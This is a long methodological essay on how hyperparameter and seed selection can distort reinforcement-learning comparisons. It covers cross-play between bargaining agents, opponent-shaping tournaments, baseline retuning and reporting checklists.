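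Accepting both welfare functions helps most in the pairing with the worst clash, where the score rises from 0.12 to 0.91 if player 1 accepts both and to 0.69 if player 2 does. But an inequity-averse player 1 that also accepts utilitarian welfare scores 0.04 to 0.07 lower than one that doesn't, with every kind of partner. These declines may be noise, and the table has no error bars to help judge that. Flexible agents are also easier to exploit, because a partner that insists on one welfare function will get the outcome that function favors.

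### Results that the selection rule could distort

Selecting settings by self-play can overstate the drop to cross-play in two ways described earlier, by picking settings that were lucky in self-play and by favoring conventions that separately trained agents don't share. For amTFT in Bach or Stravinsky, neither explains much of the drop between welfare functions. Perfectly trained agents score 1 in self-play and 0 in cross-play between welfare functions. If a worse setting made every agent choose the wrong composer 10% of the time, those scores would be about 0.8 and under 0.2. The drop would shrink from 1 but would still be more than 0.6.

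LOLA's drop from self-play to cross-play depends much more on the settings. Suppose one setting sends half the runs to Bach and half to Stravinsky, while another sends 90% to Stravinsky and the rest to Bach. If all runs score 1 in self-play, the selection rule ranks the two settings equally. But if mismatched pairs score 0, the first setting averages 0.50 in cross-play and the second 0.82. The rule is also unclear for an algorithm that has no welfare function. If Stastny and colleagues wanted some runs close to each optimum, they would have favored settings whose runs reach different outcomes. The March draft shows that LOLA can lose half its payoff, but another setting with the same self-play score might lose far less.

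Selecting settings by self-play welfare could also bias the comparison between social dilemmas and bargaining games. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the welfare functions recommend mutual cooperation, so tuning for self-play welfare pushes every run towards an outcome that also works in cross-play. In a bargaining game, the same tuning can push runs towards different outcomes. It is therefore likely to select settings that do well in cross-play for the dilemmas but not for the bargaining games, which would exaggerate the difference between them.

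Sharing settings across games offers some protection. Each algorithm has the same listed settings in the prisoner's dilemma and Bach or Stravinsky, and amTFT also has the same settings in both Coin Games. But LOLA's learning rate is 0.05 in the ordinary Coin Game and 0.1 in the asymmetric one, so a difference in its results between the two could come partly from the learning rate.

The scoring may also make cross-play results in the prisoner's dilemma look better than they were. The paper sets the zero point at −3 for each player, which it describes as the payoff for mutual defection, but the March draft gives −2 for mutual defection and −1 for mutual cooperation. If the final experiments used the draft's payoffs, a pair that always defects would score 0.5 instead of 0, and any drop in cross-play would look half as large. This matters little for LOLA, because all its pairs cooperated in cross-play.

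Comparisons between LOLA and amTFT are the least reliable. The two algorithms were run with different discount factors, episode lengths and network designs in the Coin Games. If both episode counts refer to single episodes, LOLA also trained for 82 million steps, compared with 400,000 for amTFT. Stastny and colleagues don't claim that either algorithm is better, and their results couldn't support such a claim.

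### A better-protected comparison

The comparison between same and different welfare functions is much stronger for amTFT because both sides use the same trained agents, with the same settings in the same game. If tuning made the agents look too good, it did so for both kinds of pairing. The gap is also very large, from nearly full payoffs to zero in Bach or Stravinsky and from at least 0.82 to 0.12 in the worst pairing of the asymmetric Coin Game.

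But discarding runs can widen this gap. Suppose 20% of the runs trained for utilitarian welfare in Bach or Stravinsky learned to choose Stravinsky. If the researchers kept them, two utilitarian agents from different runs would match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and a utilitarian agent would match an inequity-averse one 20% of the time. Without these runs, the figures are 100% and 0%, so the gap grows from 48 points to 100. A developer who wanted a utilitarian agent would also reject these runs, so discarding them is reasonable. But the paper doesn't report the share of rejected runs, which affects the result.

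The comparison is weaker for LOLA because Stastny and colleagues assigned the welfare functions after training, based on each run's outcome. In the asymmetric Coin Game, nearly all runs ended close to the egalitarian outcome, and they labeled the slightly less egalitarian ones "utilitarian". They point out that this difference was small and that pairs with different labels did only slightly worse than pairs with the same label. The evidence for a severe clash in that game therefore comes from amTFT.

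### Two defenses of selecting by self-play

Selecting settings by self-play matches the situation the study is about. Stastny and colleagues imagine two companies that train negotiating agents separately and deploy them without coordinating. Neither company can test its agent against the other's, so each would probably tune in self-play and discard failed runs, much as the researchers did. On this view, choosing settings by cross-play between the two companies' agents would make the study less realistic.

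But a company could still easily pair agents from its own training runs. This would show that LOLA agents from different runs settle on different agreements, but it would miss the conflict between welfare functions, because all of a company's amTFT agents pursue the same one. The defense is therefore strong for amTFT agents with different welfare functions and weaker for LOLA.

The other defense is mathematical. Suppose one pair of agents is in equilibrium and plays Bach, and another is in equilibrium and plays Stravinsky. Now suppose player 1 from the Bach pair is matched with player 2 from the Stravinsky pair. Player 2's original partner got 2, the most anyone can get against player 2, so the new player 1 gets at most 2. By the same reasoning, player 2 gets at most 1, the payoff of player 2 in the Bach pair. For any settings that lead to such equilibria, cross-play payoffs therefore can't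 exceed (2, 1), which is 60% of the utilitarian optimum.

The paper states the bound more broadly. In its version, each player gets at most the lower of its payoffs in the two equilibria, regardless of which player follows which welfare function. This is correct when each player insists on the agreement it prefers, as in this example. If each player follows the agreement the other prefers, the equilibrium argument shows only that a player gets at most the higher of its two payoffs. This seems to be the case for the pairing that scored 0.92 in the asymmetric Coin Game.

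### What the bound leaves open

The bound guarantees a drop but not its size. In Bach or Stravinsky, cross-play could score anywhere from zero to 60% of the utilitarian optimum without violating it. Two designs show how much the details can matter:

- Each agent sticks to its own composer forever, whatever its partner does. Cross-play then pays (0, 0).
- Each agent starts with its own composer, but after any mismatch it picks Bach or Stravinsky at random with equal probability in every later round. Apart from the first round, cross-play pays 1.5 and 0.75 on average, or 45% of the utilitarian optimum.

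Both designs are equilibria. With the random rule, a player 2 who breaks a Bach agreement can get at most 1 per round afterwards, the same as for keeping it. A player 1 who breaks a Stravinsky agreement can get at most 2, which is also no gain. Both designs score 1 in self-play because mismatches never occur there. Selecting by self-play therefore can't distinguish between them, although one does far better with strangers.

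The harsher punishment in the study's version of amTFT raises the same problem. It hardly affects self-play when both agents cooperate, but in the asymmetric Coin Game it makes every misunderstanding lower payoffs further. In Bach or Stravinsky, amTFT does not treat the mismatch as defection, so the zero payoffs come from the mismatch alone.

The bound also assumes exact equilibria, while training produces approximate ones. If a player could gain up to ε by changing its policy in self-play, the bound on its cross-play payoff rises by ε. ε depends on the settings, and the study does not measure it.

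### A rerun that would settle the matter

A rerun would need to separate the effect of the selection rule from the effect of the game. It could go like this:

1. Fix the discount factor, the episode length and β in advance, and use the same values for both algorithms. Score all agents by average reward per step.
2. Write down a grid of, say, 24 configurations per algorithm, including η for LOLA. Train each with five tuning seeds, and for amTFT do this once for each welfare function.
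3. Select one configuration by self-play score and another by cross-play score between seeds with the same welfare function. A company working alone could apply either rule.
4. Train both selected configurations on 20 new seeds per welfare function. Report the results with all runs included, and again without those that a developer would reject.
5. Pair agents from all runs, and report the two orders of welfare functions separately.

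The experimenter should compute error bars by resampling whole training runs instead of single pairings. Li and Wellman (2024) offer a suitable method in *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. They treat each algorithm as a strategy in a larger game, repeatedly draw agents from different seeds, and use bootstrapping to estimate how much the results vary. Their method covers self-play and cross-play together.

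For amTFT in Bach or Stravinsky, the plan takes 240 tuning runs and at most 80 test runs. At the published 16,000 steps per run, that is about 5 million steps, a sixteenth of what the settings table implies for a single LOLA run in the Coin Game. Utilitarian and inequity-averse agents seem likely to still score near zero under both selection rules, because each agent would still be trained to insist on its own composer. If they do, the main finding does not depend on self-play selection. LOLA's drop could well shrink under cross-play selection, since some settings may lead most runs to the same agreement.

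### How later work chose its settings

Later researchers have continued to develop LOLA's idea of influencing how the other player learns, now known as opponent shaping. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, compared several of these methods in a tournament. They ran each older method with its authors' published settings, adapted to the tournament where necessary, and first tried to reproduce a published result. For nearly all of these checks, they wrote down the pass rule beforehand. Many runs failed:

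| Method and game | Seeds that passed |
|---|---|
| Advantage Alignment, prisoner's dilemma | 0 of 6 |
| LOQA, settings from its paper | 1 of 3 |
| LOQA, settings from its released code | 0 of 3 |
| SHAPER, prisoner's dilemma | 1 of 3 |
| M-FOS, Coin Game | 2 of 3 |
| M-FOS with a self-play curriculum, Coin Game | 1 of 3 |

These failures don't show which settings matter, because Lee and colleagues did not vary them one at a time. Advantage Alignment has no released code for this experiment, so they had to rebuild the experiment and guess the payoffs. There were also very few seeds. One pass in three is compatible with a true pass rate from about 1% to 91%, and no passes in six with a rate of up to 46%. Still, a reader who trained a single run with the published settings for one of these methods would have a good chance of not getting the published result.

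SHAPER's results give clearer evidence about the length of play. Its original experiments used 100 matches of 100 rounds, while the tournament used 50 matches of 20 rounds. A model trained in the original format scored 3.63 in that format but only 2.67 in the tournament's. Retraining in the shorter format raised the score to 2.97, still below the pass mark of 3.15.

The Coin Game check for another method, Reciprocator, shows why controls are useful. Lee and colleagues also ran two controls, each a pair of ordinary learners without Reciprocator. One control passed too, so they treated the check as uninformative.

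Lee and colleagues' method, DUOS, learns its update rule from experience and ranked first overall. Using published settings for the older methods avoids hand-tuning them to look good or bad, but it may still favor DUOS, because other researchers chose those settings for different formats. The ranking also depended on which methods were compared. In Chicken, DUOS fell from first to third when SHAPER was added.

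*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), which trained language models to play repeated games, handled the opponents' settings differently. The researchers aimed to keep ordinary learners at their default settings, since in practice nobody controls an opponent's settings. But training was unstable, so they lowered the learning rate, reduced the number of passes over each batch of data and rescaled the rewards for all agents. Such changes can affect the result as well as the stability, because a shaping agent works by influencing its opponent's updates, which a lower learning rate makes smaller.

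The tournament results fit the 2021 contrast between dilemmas and bargaining games fairly well. In the prisoner's dilemma, DUOS agents from different training seeds cooperated about as well as copies from the same seed. Chicken is a symmetric bargaining problem in which each player can swerve or drive straight, and each wants to be the one who drives straight. If both swerve, they get 3 each, and if both drive straight, they get nothing. M-FOS and SHAPER, which had trained only against ordinary learners in this game, averaged about 3.9 against such a learner. Against each other they averaged 0.06 and 0.26, because both kept driving straight. Nobody had selected these settings for self-play welfare, so a severe clash can occur without that selection rule. However, the tournament included no asymmetric bargaining game, so we can't use it to estimate how large the drop in the 2021 study would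 have been with other settings.

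## What papers report, and what a sufficient report contains

Stastny and colleagues at least explain how they selected their settings in their 2021 bargaining study. In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer and colleagues complain that many authors don't explain where their settings came from and rarely list their tuning and test seeds. Their paper gives no counts, but a few audits do.

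### Counts from published papers

The best-known early audit, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017), covered only seven influential works on simulated robots. Five used between three and nine runs. The other two reported only their best runs, the top five in one case and the top two or three in the other. Averaging the best two of five seeds gives a result that is on average 0.83 standard deviations too high, or 8.3 points in the running example with s = 10. Henderson and colleagues also found that papers often left out the range of hyperparameter values considered.

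Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, read 75 published papers from 2016 to 2022 on cooperative multi-agent learning:

| Detail in the paper | Papers out of 75 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Length of training | 65 | 87% |
| How the authors averaged over runs | 54 | 72% |
| Number of independent runs | 53 | 71% |
| Any measure of spread | 49 | 65% |
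| Public code | 36 | 48% |
| Number of evaluation episodes | 26 | 35% |
| Statistical test | 1 | 1% |

Of the 75 papers that Gorsane and colleagues reviewed, 22 don't give the number of runs, and without it a reader can't judge an average. The review did not count how many papers report search ranges, a tuning budget or how baselines were tuned.

Audits in other fields have counted how papers handle tuning. *Investigating Reproducibility in Deep Learning-Based Software Fault Prediction* (2024) covers about 56 articles on programs that predict where software has bugs. Of these, 73% discuss tuning their own model, but 78% give no information about tuning the baselines. Only 14 articles give search ranges, and only 4 give the best values found. *Pushing the Boundary* (2024) reviews 85 papers on predicting how well software performs under different option settings. In 52 of them the authors tuned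 by hand, and in 6 they used only default values. These rates may not hold for reinforcement-learning papers, though their authors face similar pressures.

An audit of this kind measures only what papers report, so a missing detail doesn't prove that the tuning was unfair. Some of the 22 papers that give no number of runs may be based on twenty careful runs. Details missing from a paper can also be in its code, as with the 2021 bargaining study. Even a paper that lists every seed can compare a well-tuned algorithm with a poorly tuned baseline. To find out whether tuning changed a result, someone has to tune the baseline again.

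### When an old baseline catches up

QMIX is a popular algorithm for teams of agents. Each agent estimates the value of its own actions, and a network combines these estimates into one value for the team. The combined value cannot fall when one agent's value rises. Several later algorithms relaxed this rule, and their designers reported better results than QMIX on a set of combat scenarios from the video game StarCraft II.

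Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021) noticed in *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the newer programs also differed from QMIX in details unrelated to the rule, such as the optimizer and the length of the exploration phase, when agents often act at random. They first tuned these details for QMIX on each scenario separately. Its win rate rose from 0% to 100% on one of the hardest scenarios, from 0% to 93% on another and from 3% to 93% on a third. On one of these scenarios, extending the exploration phase from 100,000 to 500,000 steps added 38 points, but extending it to a million made training collapse.

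Those gains show how weak an untuned baseline can be, but the comparison isn't fair because only QMIX got the extra tuning. To make it fair, Hu and colleagues applied the same search pattern to every algorithm. QMIX then averaged 94.9% over nine hard scenarios and a hunting game, ahead of three newer related methods with 92.7%, 92.5% and 90.5%. VDN, an older and simpler method than QMIX that adds up the agents' values, reached 91.2%.

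There is strong evidence that QMIX caught up, but weaker evidence that it is better than VDN, because each score is the median of only five runs. One scenario, where QMIX won 75% of its games and VDN won 43%, accounts for 3.2 points of QMIX's 3.7-point lead.

A baseline can have several published scores even before anyone retunes it. Gorsane and colleagues compared reports of QMIX on one StarCraft scenario and found that scores differed even between papers that used the same game version and length of training. Henderson and colleagues ran three public implementations of DDPG with the same network sizes on a simulated running robot and got average returns of 4,198, 2,771 and 1,573. An author who uses the third as a baseline can more easily report an improvement.

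We can't use such cases to estimate how often published rankings are wrong, because researchers are more likely to retune a baseline they already suspect, and a study that leaves the old ranking unchanged is harder to publish.

### Reinforcement learning for language models

The same question arose when researchers began using reinforcement learning to improve language models at solving mathematical problems. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested published models under one set of conditions, without retraining them. Their seeds fix the random choices a trained model makes while writing its answers, so they are evaluation seeds, not training seeds.

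These choices can change scores substantially on short tests. AIME, an American mathematics competition, has 30 problems a year, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Across 20 evaluation seeds, the same model's score had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points on the tests studied. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, shifted accuracy by up to 15%, and using a different computer cluster shifted it by up to 8%. A bad temperature therefore makes a baseline look weak, just as a bad learning rate does.

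Hochlehnert and colleagues chose the best settings for each method and averaged ten evaluation seeds. The table compares a small model from the company DeepSeek with six models that other teams had made from it by further reinforcement learning:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B (baseline) | 28.7% | 22.3% |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 21.3% |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3% | 22.7% |
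| Open-RS3 | 29.7% | 24.7% |
| STILL-3 | 34.7% | 24.0% |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% | 27.0% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10% to 15% on several tests. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant gain for the Open-RS models or STILL-3, and a robust one only for DeepScaleR. That seems a little harsh on STILL-3. With ten seeds for each model, its lead of 6.0 points on the 2024 problems is about 2.6 standard errors, so it probably does better on those thirty problems. But the lead shrinks to 1.7 points on the 2025 problems, which suggests that it does not carry over to new ones.

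Reinforcement learning did better when it started from models without such preparation. On a longer test of 500 problems, it raised a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from 64.3% to between 76.5% and 79.4%. A version that the model's own developers had trained to follow instructions scored 82.9%, so how impressive the new methods look depends on which of the two older models is the baseline.

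These results apply only to particular finished models, because no models were retrained. DeepScaleR may be better than its baseline because its method is good or because its one released training run went well, and more evaluation seeds can't show which. The models were also small and date from early 2025 or before, so the table is no guide to the far larger training runs since then.

### The seventeen items

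Eimer and colleagues end their paper with a checklist for authors. Each item lets a reader detect a particular distortion:

| | What the authors state | What a reader can then detect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether they trained and tuned only on training tasks and report results on test tasks | Settings fitted to the very tasks in the results table |
| 2 | The tuning program and its method | Manual tuning that passes for a systematic search |
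| 3 | Every hyperparameter in the search, with its range | A best value at the edge of its range, or an important setting left at a poor default |
| 4 | Whether algorithms have the same ranges for the hyperparameters they share | A range chosen to suit one algorithm |
| 5 | The score that the search maximized | A mismatch between the score used for selection and the score in the results |
| 6 | The tuning budget | How much maximization bias to expect in tuning scores |
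| 7 | Whether every tuned method had the same budget | A lead that comes from a longer search |
| 8 | For budgets in hours, whether the hardware was comparable | Extra trials thanks to a faster machine |
| 9 | Whether every method in the results went through this procedure | Baselines with default or copied settings |
| 10 | The number of tuning seeds and the seeds themselves | A choice that rests on one or two lucky runs |
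| 11 | The number of test seeds and the seeds themselves | Seeds that served for both tuning and testing, or too few test runs |
| 12 | Whether all results come from test seeds | Tuning scores for one algorithm next to test scores for another |
| 13 | The final configuration for each algorithm and environment | Settings that change from one environment to the next |
| 14 | Where to find the code | Differences between programs that share a name and a list of settings |
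| 15 | Whether the code includes the tuning | A search that nobody else can repeat |
| 16 | The exact software versions | Effects of a library's defaults, such as ending an episode at each lost life |
| 17 | The hardware | Differences between processors, and the real cost of the experiment |

If two algorithms need learning rates of different sizes, searching the same range for both can put the best value for one of them at the edge. It is better to show that each range was wide enough than to use the same range for both. Fregonara and colleagues did this for their supervised-learning study by publishing the distribution of the winning values. They also derived all their random choices from one master seed, split so that no two parts of the experiment shared a seed, which makes the lists of seeds easy to check.

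The budget also needs a unit, because a bare number could mean either training runs or configurations with several seeds each. Reporting the number of training runs and their length avoids this ambiguity.

A report could satisfy all seventeen items and still be distorted, for example if its authors dropped tasks after seeing the results. Gorsane and colleagues examined published runs of four algorithms on 14 StarCraft scenarios. QMIX was clearly ahead of VDN overall, but they found a subset of six scenarios on which the two did equally well. Authors should name every task they tried, say how many informal trials they ran before the search, and give the time limit and the discount factor used in scoring.

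Results also depend on which checkpoint is reported. Many experimenters save the agents at intervals and report the best saved version. With 2 million training steps and an evaluation every 10,000, they pick the highest of 200 noisy scores. Gorsane and colleagues recommend this practice, but also recommend evaluating the chosen version again over 320 episodes, ten times the usual number. If those episodes are new, the resulting score excludes the luck of the earlier evaluation.

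### What multi-agent papers need to add

When there are several learners, "average return" is an incomplete entry for the checklist's line on the score that the search maximized. Authors should state whether they selected settings by self-play score, cross-play score or a mixture, and report both scores for the selected configuration, because the two can favor different settings, as they did in Hanabi.

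Papers should also describe the partner agents, separately for selection and testing. Partners can come from other seeds, configurations, algorithms or laboratories, and each source tests something different. If the same partners were used for both selection and testing, changing only the learner's seeds doesn't make the test independent.

Authors should write down a rule for discarding runs before the test, count the runs it removes, and give the results with and without them, because discarding runs can exaggerate a gap, as in the Bach or Stravinsky example. If the players' interests differ, they should also report the welfare function and each player's payoff, separately for each seat.

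### A worked report for two algorithms

Suppose a team compares algorithms A and B in a two-player cooperative game with scores from 0 to 100. The numbers below are invented. The team writes down 20 configurations for each algorithm and trains each configuration on seeds 1 to 5, which takes 200 tuning runs. For each algorithm, it selects the configuration with the highest average cross-play score among its five runs. It then trains the two selected configurations on seeds 101 to 110, which adds 20 test runs for a total of 220.

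| | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
|---|---|---|
| Configurations and tuning runs | 20 and 100 | 20 and 100 |
| Tuning score of the winner, self-play | 90 | 91 |
| Tuning score of the winner, cross-play | 75 | 70 |
| Test score, self-play (10 runs) | 88 ± 3 | 90 ± 3 |
| Test score, cross-play (45 pairs) | 67 ± 8 | 61 ± 10 |
| Test runs below 60 in self-play | 0 | 0 |
| Best configuration by self-play: tuning self-play, cross-play | 93, 52 | 95, 38 |

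The ± figures are 95% intervals. Ten runs give 45 pairs, but at most five can be chosen without reusing a run, so the team bases the cross-play intervals on five such pairs. It fixes these pairs in advance because there are 945 ways to divide ten runs into pairs, and some would give flattering intervals. For A, the five scores are 71, 58, 69, 74 and 63. Their mean is 67 and their standard deviation is 6.4, so the standard error is 6.4/√5 = 2.9. The multiplier for five values is 2.776, which gives ±8. For B, the scores are 62, 66, 49, 70 and 58.

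Algorithm A leads by 6 points in cross-play, with an interval from about −5 to 17, so the experiment doesn't settle which algorithm coordinates better with partners from other runs. If the team had treated the 45 pairs as independent, with the same spread, the lead would have looked like nearly four standard errors.

The other rows show that the winners lost 8 and 9 points of cross-play between tuning and testing, about as much as luck alone would produce if all twenty configurations were equally good. The last row, which takes no extra training because the tuning runs already exist, shows that selecting by self-play would probably have picked much worse partners for strangers. Its figures are tuning scores, though, and need test runs before anyone relies on them.

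The design also allocates its runs poorly for this question. Detecting a true difference of 6 points would take about 24 separate pairs, or 48 test runs, for each algorithm, according to the formula for the number of seeds. Cutting the grids to ten configurations would free 100 runs, enough for these tests, but could miss a better configuration.

### Reporting a study tuned by hand

Hand-tuned studies can't fill in every line of the checklist, but they can include a log. The experimenter adds a line after each trial, including crashed ones, and keeps the same log for the baseline. An invented example:

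| Trial | Algorithm | Change | Reason | Seeds | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New | Settings from older code | Starting point | 1–3 | 41 | Keep |
| 2 | New | Learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0003 | Score rose, then collapsed | 1–3 | 55 | Keep |
| 3 | New | Entropy coefficient from 0.01 to 0.05 | Agents repeated one action | 1–3 | 52 | Undo |
| 4 | Baseline | Published settings | Starting point | 1–3 | 48 | Keep |

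A paper can state, for example, "We tried 34 settings for the new algorithm and 9 for the baseline, all on seeds 1 to 3. We stopped when five changes in a row brought no improvement. We then fixed both configurations and trained each once on ten new seeds." A reader can see from this that the new algorithm had almost four times as many trials. Giving the baseline another 25 trials before training on the new seeds is better than only reporting the difference.

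If nobody kept a log, the authors can still give a range for the number of trials ("between 20 and 50 trials, from memory") and say who tuned the baseline. They shouldn't describe the final settings as the result of a grid search if weeks of manual work had already narrowed the ranges the grid covered.

*Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), a study of two small control problems, is a good example of frank reporting. It lists its eight seeds by number, calls that number small, and warns that its intervals reflect variation between episodes, not between seeds. It also discloses that the authors chose the method for their main comparison after seeing results. These disclosures don't strengthen the evidence, but they let readers judge how far to trust it.

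### The objection that this costs too much

Doing 220 runs is easy in a matrix game but infeasible for a large language model. According to *What Broke & Why*, detecting a gain of 3 percentage points takes 44 seeds for each of two methods, or 88 training runs, before any tuning. Hochlehnert and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that reliable benchmarking of reinforcement learning is computationally infeasible.

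When each run takes a month, there is a serious objection to repeating training, but the team can still report in an afternoon how many configurations it tried, on which seeds, and how much effort it put into the baseline. Large projects usually involve many smaller trial runs, and these belong in the tuning budget.

Authors who don't have the compute for repeated training runs can make a narrower claim. They can show that one trained model scores higher than another by evaluating both on many seeds, which takes little compute. The claim that one algorithm is better than another is about training, so it needs several training runs of each. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) compares two algorithms, PPO and GRPO, on a 3-billion-parameter model that solves number puzzles. PPO scored 0.5665 and GRPO 0.5747, and the paper calls their performance comparable instead of declaring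 GRPO better. Even that is more than one score per algorithm can support, because such a comparison can hide a real difference as easily as it can suggest a false one.

Even a small tuning budget can be divided equally, and Gorsane and colleagues recommend tuning all baselines with the same amount of compute. With twelve runs in total, each of two algorithms could have four configurations tried on one seed and two test runs of the best one. The result would apply only to that budget, because rankings can change with more tuning, as Omi and colleagues found. It would also be very uncertain. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for agents that must respect safety limits, the average width of the confidence intervals was about 90% with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. The order of the methods was still unclear with three seeds. On two tasks, the first three runs gave similar results, but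 the next 17 contradicted them. With two test runs per algorithm, authors should report both scores and not claim a ranking.

A team can also avoid tuning runs by committing to published settings before it sees any results, and it then adds no maximization bias of its own. But those settings may suit an algorithm's original task better than the new one, as when DQN failed on the moon-landing task with borrowed defaults. Copying settings tuned on a small model to a large one carries a similar risk, since good settings often stop working well when the amount of training data changes.

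Using a single configuration for all tasks is a compromise. When Patterson and colleagues repeated their simulated searches, the chosen learning rate varied widely if they tuned for each environment separately, but fairly little if they tuned once across all environments. When repeated searches choose nearly the same setting, other teams can more easily adopt it without running their own search. For a large model, though, even one such search may take too much compute, and the team then has to present its result as what happened in one run with the settings it chose.
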